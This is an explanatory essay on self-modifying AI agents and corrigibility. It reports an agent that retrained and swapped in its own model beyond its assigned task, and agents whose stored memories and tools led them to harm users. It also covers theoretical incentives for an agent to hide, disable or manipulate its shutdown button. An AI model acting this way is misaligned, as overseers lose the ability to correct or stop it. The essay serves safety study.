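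Gupta, Jalote and Barua (1996), in *A formal framework for on-line software version change*, defined such an update as valid if, roughly, the running program eventually reaches a state that the new version could have reached from a fresh start. An update that leaves the greenhouse readings unconverted meets this condition if every sensor reports again. Gupta et al. also proved that validity is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can correctly determine whether every possible update is valid.

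No procedure can determine whether every update to a running program is valid. For example, a new version might have a marker in memory that is 0 after a fresh start and stays 0, while in the running program the marker is 1. If the marker is 1, the new code runs another program, Q. If Q finishes, the new code clears Q's data and sets the marker to 0, so the update is valid only if Q finishes. A procedure that could check every update could therefore also determine whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

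Engineers avoid the problem by allowing only some kinds of update. For example, they might replace a function only while it isn't running, and only if the data format stays the same and the new function always returns the same results as the old one. The update is then valid because the new version could have reached the program's current state. Whether two functions always agree is also undecidable in general, but a programmer can often prove it for a particular pair. But any automatic check must either reject some valid updates or accept some invalid ones.

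Stopping the program first avoids this difficulty only for data in working memory. If the greenhouse program saves its last readings in a file, the new version can misread the 20 after a restart just as it could during a live update.

### What survives in an AI agent

The table shows what normally happens to each part of an agent when an operator stops it and starts it again.

| Part of the agent | After a restart |
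|---|---|
| Running process | Cleared |
| Context, the text the model is working from | Cleared, unless the harness saves and reloads it |
| Memory files | Kept |
| Tools the agent has written | Kept |
| Instructions the agent has edited | Kept if saved |
| Weights | Loaded again from a stored file |

The last row depends on which file the system loads. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of its own weights. Its best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. Every session began from the original weights, so the edits didn't accumulate. The November 2026 preprint covers only one family of models, and nobody has replicated it.

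Other agents keep their changes through a restart. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself*, MiniMax built a research agent around an internal version of its model, with a persistent memory that the agent updates itself. Notes in ordinary language have no fixed format that software could check or convert. If an agent has noted that it should search twice because the tool shows only twenty matches, and a rewrite later removes that limit, the agent may go on searching twice after every restart.

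### How memory changed behaviour

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how stored experience affects agents whose weights stay fixed. They wrote 40 cases about sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, a model read a record of past actions and their ratings, then answered a new request. In one medical case, the record favoured calming advice, and the model told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply.

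Averaged over the models tested, 71.8 percent of answers followed what had earned good ratings, at the expense of the user or the business. Without the record, none of the models gave such an answer. When the instructions said that the memories were only for reference and that the model must decide for itself, the share fell to 51.4 percent. The researchers wrote the records to create a conflict, so the figures don't show how often one would arise in practice. But the comparison shows that the record caused the behaviour and that removing the record would have stopped it.

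In a separate simulation, a customer-service agent built its own memory over 100 rounds, and Shao and colleagues tested it on ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. Restarting the agent at round 70 would not have removed that lesson. The simulation used only one scenario and ten test requests, so it illustrates how memory can go wrong more than it measures how quickly this happens.

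Saved tools can cause similar trouble. In 25 further cases, agents first did a harmless task for which they might write a tool, such as unpacking an archive. They then got a similar task with a hidden danger, such as an archive whose file names could make the tool write outside the intended folder. On average, eight models acted unsafely in 65.5 percent of the second tasks. The tool was faulty in 34.5 percent of all cases, and the agent used a sound tool carelessly in another 31 percent. Deleting the tools would therefore prevent at most about half of the unsafe actions. The main results don't compare these agents with agents that had no saved tool for the second task, so they don't show how much the reuse contributed.

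A tool that is adequate for its original job can also be wrong for a later one. One agent wrote a tool that removed names, phone numbers and other listed details from customer data. It later used the tool on medical records, and the tool left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. The short list was a latent fault, which the agent exposed by reusing the tool for a different task.

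### An agent that replaced its own model

A change to an agent's stored weights can affect everything it does. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the AI security company Irregular in September 2026, describes an agent that made such a change during routine maintenance.

The researchers ran an open-weights model, which anyone can download and modify, on their own system. One instance powered a coding agent, and another powered an application that the agent had to maintain. Both instances loaded the same stored weights. The application translated ordinary requests into kelp, a query language the researchers had invented, and at first it got none of the test queries right.

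The agent was told that users were receiving incorrect answers and was asked to make the system handle the queries correctly. The instructions didn't mention training, changing weights or deploying a new model. The agent could edit the application's code, but it also had access to the weights, the training software and the tools to deploy a new model. It concluded that the shared model was causing the problem, trained it further and replaced the stored version. Later instances of the coding agent would then run on the retrained model.

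Restarting the agent would not have undone this, because the new process would have loaded the new weights. Restoring the application's code would not have undone it either. A restart had previously brought back the same model, but after the repair it loaded one that nobody had separately approved.

The set-up made this outcome more likely. The model could hardly have known an invented language, so further training was a reasonable repair, and the agent had everything it needed to carry it out. Irregular found that agents proposed training more often when they had access to weights and training tools, but less often when the application offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they completed the whole replacement less reliably. The result shows that an ordinary request can lead to such a replacement, but not how common this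 is in companies that run their own models.

The researchers also showed that a model updated in this way could absorb sensitive information and later reproduce it without access to the source. Deleting the source file would not remove the information from the model. They recommend deciding separately whether an agent may change the model and whether a changed model may go into service.

### What an operator has to restore

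To restart a system in a known state, the operator has to restore its code, weights, instructions, memory, saved tools and settings. These should all come from the same moment. Suppose Irregular's agent trained the model on Wednesday and on Thursday saved a note that the application's instructions no longer needed to explain kelp. If the operator then restored only Tuesday's weights, the note would still be there, and the agent might remove an explanation that the old model needed.

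The copies have to be somewhere the agent can't write, or a rewrite could change them too. The operator can check them with a checksum, a short value computed from a file's contents that almost certainly changes if the file does. This works even for weights, although a mismatch doesn't show what the change does. A matching checksum shows only that the file is the one that was saved, so the operator also has to test the saved version.

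The timing of the copy also matters. Restoring the customer-service agent from a round 60 copy would bring back the lesson about refunds. A copy from round 50 would avoid this but lose anything useful the agent had learned in between. If nobody knows when the fault arose, the operator needs something like Spirit's crippled mode, which would start the agent with approved weights and instructions, an empty memory and no saved tools. The operator can then restore the old notes and tools a few at a time, testing the agent after each addition. The setting that keeps the old memory out must survive a restart, unlike the bit on Spirit, and the agent must not be able to change it.

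## Whether a shutdown command survives self-modification

An operator can restart an agent in a known state only if the agent stops when told to. The Spirit rover stayed on because its shutdown procedure was stuck. An agent that plans ahead could have a reason to stay on, because it can usually achieve more of its goal while it is running. If it can rewrite itself, it could delete the code that obeys the shutdown command. It could also lose that code in an ordinary rewrite, because its goal gives it no reason to preserve the code.

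### When an agent would change its own code

In 2011 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied which idealised agents would change their own code. One of their thought experiments is the Simpleton Gambit, summarised in a short entry of the same name on the online forum LessWrong. Someone offers an agent a higher reward than it could get in any other way, on the condition that it modifies itself so that it can only ever take one default action. A reward-maximising agent accepts. If it was wrong about the offer, it ends up with very little, because it can no longer act to recover.

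*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) compares agents that seek reward, a goal, accurate predictions or knowledge. Each agent has a "delusion box" that it can use to alter its own inputs. The box undermines the first three agents. The reward seeker, for example, can feed itself the highest possible reward, and the predictor can feed itself something easy to predict. Only the knowledge seeker behaves as intended, because it learns nothing about the world from inputs it writes itself.

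Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's code as well. The reward seeker now acts like an agent whose only task is to survive, because the box already supplies the maximum reward and a change to the agent's code is the main thing that could end it. Such an agent would therefore give up its code for a high enough reward and otherwise defend it. Everitt and colleagues' perfect maximiser also preserves its goal, which helps an operator only if the goal includes obeying the shutdown command.

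### Five conditions for a shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. They study the simplest kind of correction, a shutdown button, and set five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to press it.
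4. It has an incentive to build other agents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The condition on successors covers self-modification, because after a rewrite it is the successor that receives the command.

An obvious design gives the agent its normal utility if nobody presses the button, and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose normal work is worth 10, shutting down is worth 2, and the chance of a press is 50 percent. The agent can hide the button, which lowers the value of normal work to 9 and the chance of a press to 10 percent. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, and hiding it is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, so the agent hides it.

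If normal work gives a reward of 10 and shutting down gives 20, the agent has an incentive to get its shutdown button pressed, and might behave alarmingly to make that happen. A shutdown reward of exactly 10 removes the incentives to cause or prevent a press, but only until the value of normal work changes. If the agent finds a way to get 30 from its work, it again has a reason to hide the button.

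### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed adjusting the reward so that the two cases always have the same expected value. This is called utility indifference. Soares and colleagues' version is:

U = U_N, if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a), if somebody does

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] - E[U_S | press, a]

Here U_N is the normal utility, U_S is a utility that rewards shutting down, and a is what the agent does before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button. In the example, if shutting down earns 2 and carrying on after a press earns 0, then f is 10 - 2 = 8. The agent expects 10 whether or not someone presses the button. Hiding the button would lower both values to 9, so the agent does not hide it. After a press, f can no longer change. Shutting down is worth 2 + 8 = 10 and carrying on is worth 0 + 8 = 8, so the agent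 shuts down.

The design fails completely when the agent builds successors. Suppose the agent must write software for the greenhouse pumps. One version stops the pumps when someone presses the button, and has a normal utility of 9.9. The other omits this check, which saves a little work, and has a normal utility of 10. If someone presses the button and the pumps keep running, they flood the greenhouse, and U_S is -100.

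For the pumps that do not respond to the button, f is 10 - (-100) = 110, so the agent expects -100 + 110 = 10 even if the button is pressed and a flood follows. For the pumps that stop, it expects only 9.9 whether or not the button is pressed, so it chooses the pumps that do not respond. The adjustment cancels out, in the agent's calculation, any harm that follows from a successor that does not respond to shutdown commands. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will not give up even the smallest amount of utility to preserve shutdown behaviour. The same holds when it rewrites its own code.

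Indifference also leaves a subtler incentive to manipulate the button. Suppose the agent will get 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the value without a press is 10, and f raises the value with a press to 10 too. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though it has no effect on the coin. An agent that cannot reach its button might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad news, so that people press the button.

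Armstrong's original version avoids the failure with successors, but it still makes the agent act as if it held false beliefs, so it may take bad gambles. Any repair must also specify how much effort the agent should put into keeping its successors obedient. If this goal overrides all others, the agent might use up its resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) designed a safety layer that gives agents an incentive to protect the layer's most important parts, and proved that it works in a large class of simplified worlds. The proofs exclude hostile worlds, where something may be strong enough to break the layer. How an agent should behave after a successful attack remains an open problem.

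### How interruptions can distort learning

An agent that learns by trial and error may come to avoid its off switch without planning to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains on half of the robot's trips outside, and then someone switches it off and brings it in, so it earns nothing. The average trip therefore earns 0.5, less than sorting does, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers would prefer it to fetch boxes. A robot could learn to disable its off switch in the same way.

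Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a period in which the agent must follow a different rule, such as "stop moving". They call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, its own choices approach those that would be best if it were never interrupted again.

Whether this happens depends on the learning method. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table with the estimated value of each action in each situation. After every step, they move the entry for the last action towards a target:

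Q-learning target = reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa target = reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

Suppose γ is 0.9, going outside earns nothing in itself, carrying a box is worth 1, stopping is worth 0, and nothing after a single trip counts. The Q-learning target for going outside is 0.9 whether or not someone interrupts the robot, because carrying the box is still the best next action. Sorting is worth only 0.6, so the robot goes out. The Sarsa target is 0.9 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. The average is 0.45, which is less than 0.6, so the robot stays in. Orseau and Armstrong make Sarsa safe with a small change. After an interruption, it learns from an action its own policy might have chosen instead of the one it was forced to take.

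The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation. If interruptions always succeeded in some situation, the agent might never learn how well its own choice would have worked there. The switch must therefore sometimes fail, though less and less often. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow, the chance that a press has no effect at step t is c/ln(t), where c is at most 1. With c = 1, a press fails about 14 percent of the time at step 1,000 and 7 percent of the time at step one million. A smaller c makes failures rarer but slows learning. Such failures may be acceptable for routine corrections, but not for an emergency stop.

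The theory also assumes that the reward function is correct and that the agent cannot edit itself. The interruption mechanism is part of the agent, but none of the agent's actions can alter it. If an action could, a Q-learner that learns as though nobody will interrupt it again would have no reason either to remove the mechanism or to keep it. A rewrite that dropped the mechanism to save computing time would then look like an improvement, much as the unstoppable pumps did.

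### Giving obedience the largest weight

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five separate scores. In order of priority, they reward waiting for a person's permission, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of the scores, with weights chosen so that a lower priority can't outweigh a higher one.

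For instance, if the task score lies between -1 and 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. Waiting for permission adds 7 and acting without it subtracts 7, a difference of 14. The agent could gain at most 13 on the other scores by not waiting, so in a one-round game it always waits.

Soares and colleagues had already argued against relying on penalties for deception, because an agent that would benefit from deceiving people may look for a way to do so that the designers' definition of deception doesn't cover. This objection still partly applies to Nayebi's proof, which assumes that the five scores measure the right things. For example, a message can be true but leave out something crucial, and Nayebi relies on the score for irreversible effects to cover such cases.

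Over several rounds, the agent may also create other agents, its successors. Nayebi's theorem assumes that each successor automatically gets the same five scores. This meets the condition on successors only if something enforces the copying. The theorem doesn't show that an agent free to write any successor would choose an obedient one.

The scores and the agent's planning will also contain errors. Let a failure be any round in which the agent acts without permission, switches itself off, lies or causes an irreversible effect. Nayebi's bound for T rounds is:

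P(any failure) ≤ ε × C × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + ... + 1/γ^(T-1))

Here ε combines the two kinds of error, and C is smaller when the safety margins are larger. If ε is zero, the chance of failure is zero. Otherwise the bound grows with every round because, as in Tětek and colleagues' model, an error that looks small from the first round can be large by the time it matters.

The proof works only if obeying now is worth more than anything the agent could gain later by disobeying, which requires a low discount factor γ. Nayebi puts the limit at one third in the most favourable case, but this seems too high. If all three safety margins are at least m, the weights on the four safety scores must be at least 2m, m, m and m, which add up to 5m. The proof then requires m to exceed 10m × γ/(1-γ), so γ must be below 1/11. Such an agent gives almost no weight to anything more than a step ahead. Even at this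 limit, the sum in brackets is 12 for two rounds, 16,105 for five and about 2.6 billion for ten.

For larger discount factors, Nayebi suggests capping the rewards, but it is unclear how this would help, since a cap would also reduce the reward for obeying. The bound is a worst case, so a real agent might do far better. Over more than a few rounds, though, the bound guarantees very little unless the errors are almost zero.

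### Checking an agent that someone has changed

An attacker might remove the five scores, or a faulty rewrite might damage them. Nayebi proves that no procedure can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the shutdown conditions. The proof uses the same argument as the one for updates to running programs, with an agent that runs some program and disobeys only if that program finishes.

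It may still be possible to prove that a particular agent always obeys, especially if it follows a simple fixed routine. Designers could therefore allow only the kinds of agents they can check. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to accept this restriction, and instead proposes checking any agent over a limited number of steps. The checker simulates the agent many times and estimates how often it violates the conditions. The method adds random noise to the results so that a company could have its agent checked without revealing the weights.

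Nayebi defines an agent as safe only if it has no chance of a violation within the chosen period. But the test in the proof passes any agent whose estimated violation rate is below one quarter, so an agent that disobeys in one run out of ten would usually pass. A stricter checker could leave out the noise and reject an agent after a single violation, but it would still need about 3,000 runs without a violation to be 95 percent confident that the agent disobeys less than once in 1,000 runs.

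The check also doesn't test later steps. If the greenhouse program acts once an hour, 1,000 steps cover about 42 days, so a rewrite that makes the program ignore the stop command from day 60 would pass. Repeating the check every month from the program's current state would reveal the fault in time if the simulation reproduces whatever triggers it.

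## What mathematics says about a program predicting itself

Nayebi's proof that no procedure can check every agent for obedience rests on a limit that also affects a program predicting its own behaviour. A self-modifying system makes such a prediction whenever it proposes a rewrite. The three reasons people give for why the prediction must fail are each true only in a limited form, and each has its own proof. They are that self-prediction is impossible, that it takes too long, and that the predictor has to be at least as complex as the system.

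### A program that does the opposite of its forecast

In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved his recursion theorem, which establishes that for any task that takes a program's text as input, some program performs that task on its own text.

One way to write such a program is in two parts. The first part is a line that stores a text under the name T. The second part is the rest of the code, and T is an exact copy of it. When the second part runs, it writes out the line that stores T and then writes T underneath, which gives it the text of the whole program. T doesn't have to contain itself, because the program uses it twice, once in quotation marks as data and once as code.

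Now suppose someone has a predictor that reads the text of any program and forecasts whether the program will print 0 or 1. The following program, which I'll call the reversing program, contains a copy of the predictor and defeats it:

1. Write out your own text.
2. Run the predictor on it.
3. If the forecast is 0, print 1. If the forecast is 1, print 0.

Either forecast the predictor gives for the reversing program is wrong. The predictor can avoid a mistake only by giving no forecast, for example by running forever, and then the reversing program prints nothing. So no predictor gives a correct forecast for every program. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument.

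The contradiction arises because the program uses the forecast before it acts. If the greenhouse program forecasts at dawn whether it will water at noon and then ignores the forecast, this argument gives no reason for the forecast to be wrong. The contradiction does not require great complexity. A reversing program of about thirty lines can defeat a ten-line predictor, and the one for a million-line predictor might have a million and twenty.

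A useful program could still make its own forecast wrong by accident. Suppose the greenhouse program opens the valve at noon only if it forecasts that the beds will get no water that day. The designers meant the forecast to cover rain and other valves, but it also covers the program's own valve. If the beds get no water from those other sources, either forecast will be wrong, because the program waters the beds when it forecasts no water and leaves them dry when it forecasts water.

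### Halting and other questions about behaviour

The same construction proves Turing's result on the halting problem, that no checker can always determine whether a program will stop or run forever. If such a checker existed, a program could run the checker on its own text, then loop forever if the answer is "stops" and stop if the answer is "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about that program, so it can't exist. The earlier proofs about program updates and obedient agents relied on this result.

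Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) mention in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* that for every formal system, there is a program that never stops although the system can't prove it. If a system proved only true statements and could prove of every such program that it never stops, anyone could run a program while searching for a proof that it never stops. Either the program would stop or the search would find a proof. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

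Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to other behaviour. If some programs have a property of what programs do, such as never opening the valve when the water tank is empty, and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property. The proof assumes that such a checker exists and picks a program A with the property and a program B without it. A new program can then run the checker on its own text and behave like B if the checker returns yes and like A if it returns no, so the checker is wrong about this program either way.

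The theorem doesn't cover every property of a program. The program's length is easy to find, and running it for a thousand steps shows what it prints in that time. A checker can also be right every time it answers if it is allowed to give no answer for some programs.

### Two computers that predict each other

These proofs use Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited memory, so the results may not apply to real computers, which have a fixed amount. In *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems*, Wolpert proves a limit that applies to real machines.

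Suppose two computers must each give a one-bit answer by noon. The first has to predict the second's answer, and the second has to predict the opposite of the first's answer. If both were right, their answers would be both the same and different, so at least one must be wrong. Wolpert concludes that two computers can't both be infallible about each other. He assumes only that how one computer is set up doesn't restrict how the other can be.

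The theorem holds regardless of a computer's speed or memory, and even if its input contains the correct answer. It applies to computers more powerful than a Turing machine. The theorem also implies that if a second copy of a computer could exist, the computer cannot predict every other system without error, because the other system might be the copy.

The theorem still allows one computer to predict another perfectly, as long as the second does not also predict the first, and Wolpert gives an example of this. It shows only that some forecast must fail, and Wolpert leaves open how often such errors would occur.

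### When a forecast takes as long as the event

The obvious way for a program to predict itself is to run a copy. If the program includes a forecasting step, the copy must run another copy, and so on without end. If the copy leaves out that step, the method can work, but on the same computer it takes about as long as the original run. That may be acceptable when a system is testing a candidate version before adopting it, but not when it is deciding what to do in the next second.

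No general method can save much of this time. A predictor can correctly handle every program that finishes within a million steps by running it to the end. But if a predictor always answers within 900,000 steps, the reversing program could run it and still finish within a million steps, so the predictor must be wrong about the reversing program.

Many individual programs do have shortcuts. Zwirn and Delahaye illustrate this with elementary cellular automata, which are rows of black or white cells. At every step, each cell gets a new colour that depends only on its own colour and its two neighbours' colours. Three cells have eight possible colour combinations, and a rule picks black or white for each combination, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules, numbered 0 to 255.

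If the first row has one black cell, computing each row in turn up to the 1,000th takes about a million cell updates. Under Rule 158 the rows follow a regular pattern, so a program can write the 2,001 cells of that row directly. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for Rule 30, whose rows look irregular. The physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured that most complex systems have no such shortcut, and called this computational irreducibility.

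Irreducibility is hard to define precisely. Requiring every program to compute exactly the same rows as the automaton would be too strict, because a program could compute slightly altered rows and correct the last one. Zwirn and Delahaye therefore call a process irreducible if every program that computes its nth state, for all n, also produces data along the way from which it could quickly compute each earlier state in order. "Quickly" means in negligible time compared with the average time per state in the fastest step-by-step simulation.

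An irreducible process provably has no shortcut. By the definition of irreducibility, any program that computes the nth state can be made to write out all the earlier states too, with a small addition that hardly slows it down. The modified program is a step-by-step simulation, so the original can't have been much faster than the best such simulation. "Much faster" means by more than a constant factor, since a better computer can always speed up a calculation to some extent. The definition has to cover all n because a program can store and print any single known answer.

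Nobody has proved that any specific process is irreducible. Zwirn and Delahaye list Rule 30, Rule 110 and the calculation of n! as candidates. Israeli and Goldenfeld, however, say in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that Rule 110 is proven to be irreducible, because it can carry out any computation given the right first row. That property makes it unlikely that a large shortcut works for every possible first row, but one could still exist for the row with a single black cell. The question is unsettled even for a rule with eight lines, so the claim that a particular AI system is irreducible is also a conjecture.

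### How complex a predictor has to be

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, studied programs that read the start of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. In his definition, a predictor can learn a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence, K, is the length of the shortest program that generates it.

For every predictor, Legg constructs a sequence on which all its forecasts are wrong, by making each digit the opposite of the forecast. For example, suppose a predictor first forecasts 0 and after that always forecasts a repeat of the last digit. The sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, ... defeats it every time. In general, a program can generate the sequence by running the predictor and reversing each answer, so:

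K(sequence) ≤ K(predictor) + c

Here c is a constant that is the same for all predictors, so every predictor fails on some sequence that is barely more complex than the predictor itself. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n. Legg also shows that a complexity slightly above n is enough.

A program that predicts a single sequence can be much simpler than the sequence itself. If a sequence starts with a million random digits and continues with zeros forever, a tiny program that always forecasts 0 will eventually be right every time. For any computable sequence, there is a predictor barely longer than the program that generates it. Legg proves that some single sequences need a predictor about as complex as themselves, but these are so slow to generate that no practical system could produce them.

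Even a complex program can contain a full description of itself. With Kleene's construction, the whole program is only about twice as long as its working part. But a computer with 8 gigabytes of memory can't always store a separate copy of all 8 gigabytes there, because the data may not compress. A program that forecasts its own behaviour may therefore have to rely on an incomplete record of its current state.

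For realistic systems, Legg's results suggest that time is the greater obstacle. Suppose that, from some point on, a system produces its nth digit in fewer than 2^n steps, as any practical program would. Legg describes one short predictor that learns to predict all such sequences. To predict digit n + 1, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps, keeps those that match the digits so far, and uses the first of these in a fixed order. With n = 100, this takes about 6 × 10^60 steps. A sequence that defeats this predictor takes even longer to generate, because the program generating it has to run the predictor for every digit.

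Complexity also limits what anyone can prove about a predictor. Legg shows that every consistent formal system has a level, probably around 1,000 bits, above which no proof can establish that a given predictor learns every sequence up to that complexity. If such a proof existed, a short program could find it by searching through all possible proofs, and then print the predictor. But a predictor that learns all those sequences has no short description, so no short program can print it.

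*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2018) considers systems whose complexity keeps growing without large drops, using measures that count random data as simple. It proves that no general method can answer certain questions about such a system's future. But the proof assumes an unlimited number of possible states, which no real computer has.

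### Small programs and finite machines

Predicting every program is impossible, but designers can restrict which programs are allowed. For example, they might allow only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts. A greenhouse program that reads four sensors once an hour for 24 hours takes 96 readings and stops. Every program of this kind finishes, so a predictor can run it to find out what it does. However, no program of this kind can predict all the programs in its class. If one could, the reversing program would also belong to the class, and the predictor would get it wrong.

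A machine with finite memory can also, in principle, be checked exhaustively. In the first section's example, a rewrite made the greenhouse program ignore dead sensors, and it halted with a division-by-zero error when all four lost power. That version acts only on the current readings. If each sensor gives a whole percentage from 0 to 100 or no reading, there are 102^4 possible inputs, or about 108 million. A computer that tests a million per second would find the error and finish in under two minutes.

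Stored data can quickly make testing every combination impractical. The original version stores each sensor's last reading, which raises the number of combinations to about 10^16, so the same test would take more than 350 years.

The halting problem is also solvable for a machine with finite memory. If the machine gets no new input and uses no randomness, it either stops or returns to an earlier state and repeats itself forever, so a checker can run it until one of these happens. But one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states, and waiting for a repeat may be impractical. The checker also needs some memory, so a machine can't use this method on all of its own memory.

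### Proving one property

A designer often doesn't need to predict every action. Suppose the last piece of code before the greenhouse valve adds up how long the valve has been open in the past hour and shuts it after 20 minutes. To prove that the valve is never open for more than 20 minutes in any hour, the designer needs only this code and a guarantee that the rest of the program can't change it or get around it. The rest could be a neural network that nobody understands, or even the reversing program.

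Rice's theorem doesn't prevent a proof that a program has a particular property when the designer wrote the program to have it. Vinge's principle calls for approval based on this kind of proof, and Löb's theorem doesn't block that approval unless it relies on proofs that a successor has yet to find.

The proof guarantees only the property it states. A valve that never opens stays within the watering limit, but the plants die. If a later rewrite changes the protected code, someone has to prove the property again.

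### Predicting the outline

A forecast can also leave out detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for simpler versions of all 256 elementary automata. They divided the cells into blocks, replaced each block with one symbol and searched for a simpler rule for how the symbols change. Running the original automaton and then replacing the blocks with symbols has to give the same result as replacing them first and then running the simpler rule.

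Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. These blocks follow Rule 128, under which a block stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. A stretch of 20 black blocks therefore loses one at each end per step and disappears after ten steps, or 30 steps of Rule 146. The forecast is exact for the blocks but doesn't show where single black cells will be.

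They found simpler versions for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 30 was among the 16 failures, and they don't know whether more computing power would have helped. A simpler version can also be correct but useless. They simplified Rule 110 by looking only for the pattern white, black, white, black, white. Rule 110 never produces this pattern, so the simpler version correctly predicts that it will always be absent, but we learn almost nothing from this about what the automaton does.

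A forecast of the greenhouse program's total water use next month might be accurate even if nobody can predict each time the valve opens. Whether that forecast is enough depends on what could go wrong, since a monthly total won't show that the valve failed to open for an hour on the hottest day.

### Forecasts that include chance

The reversing program defeats any forecast of 0 or 1, but it leaves room for a forecast of 50 percent. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, developed this idea. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions for a program. Theirs takes a program M and a number p, and answers whether M prints 1 with a probability greater than p. M may use the same oracle. The rules are:

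- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If it is less than p, the oracle answers 0.
- If it equals p, the oracle may answer at random.

The reversing program becomes M = 1 - O(M, 0.5), which queries the oracle about itself and prints the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered 1, M would always print 0, making the answer wrong. Always answering 0 fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers 1 half the time, M prints 1 with probability exactly 0.5. Random answers are allowed in that case, so there is no contradiction. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle exists that follows these rules for every program that is certain to finish and print 0 or 1.

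They apply this to Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. If both players could predict each other perfectly, neither could settle on a choice, the same conflict as in Wolpert's proof. With the oracle, each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability, which is the standard solution in game theory. An oracle that only solves the halting problem for ordinary programs wouldn't help, because the players themselves use an oracle.

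The oracle's forecast is less informative than a definite prediction, because it gives the correct odds but not what M will print on a given run. This fits Legg's finding that a predictor that flips coins does no better than guessing against a sequence built to defeat it.

No ordinary program can replace the full oracle either, because the oracle's answers aren't computable. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) notes that some of these oracles are "limit computable", meaning a program can produce estimates that converge to the oracle's probabilities. The program can't in general compute how close its estimates are. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses such oracles to let players reason about each other's strategies without an infinite regress.

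The oracle's answers are computable in smaller cases. Fallenstein and colleagues consider a finite set of programs that query the oracle only about each other, with a fixed limit on the number of queries. They turn the problem of finding the oracle's answers into a game with a finite number of players, and any method that solves the game also gives those answers.

### Two arguments about AI

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that people can't precisely and consistently predict the actions of an AI system smarter than they are. His proof generalises the earlier point about strong chess programs. A person who could predict all the system's decisions would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the assumption that the system is smarter.

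Yampolskiy's proof applies only when a system is smarter than whoever is predicting it, so it doesn't cover a system predicting itself. It also depends on what help the person may have. Someone with an exact copy of a chess program that uses no randomness can run it on a second computer to learn the program's next move before it is played. Yampolskiy could reply that the person and the copy together are as good at chess as the program, but then the proof covers only people without such a copy. Even for them, it shows only that they will fail to predict some decisions, not how many or which ones.

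Yampolskiy accepts that much remains predictable. The developers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, didn't know which moves it would make, but they expected it to try to win. He also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld's work on simplified forecasts. His conclusion that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility" is therefore too strong. The limit on the greenhouse valve holds whatever the rest of the program does, so a person can rely on it without predicting the program's decisions. Complete safety may be impossible for other reasons, such as the difficulty of stating everything a system must not do.

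Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, does address self-prediction. The preprint combines Gödel's incompleteness theorem with chaos, in which small errors of measurement grow exponentially. In a chaotic system, forecasts are useful only up to a horizon:

T = (1/λ) × log(δ/(C × ε))

Here ε is the initial error, δ is the largest acceptable error, λ is the rate at which errors grow, and C is a constant. Suppose C is 1 and errors grow tenfold each day. If the initial error is 0.001 degrees and the limit is 1 degree, the horizon is three days. Measuring the initial state ten times more accurately extends the horizon by only one day.

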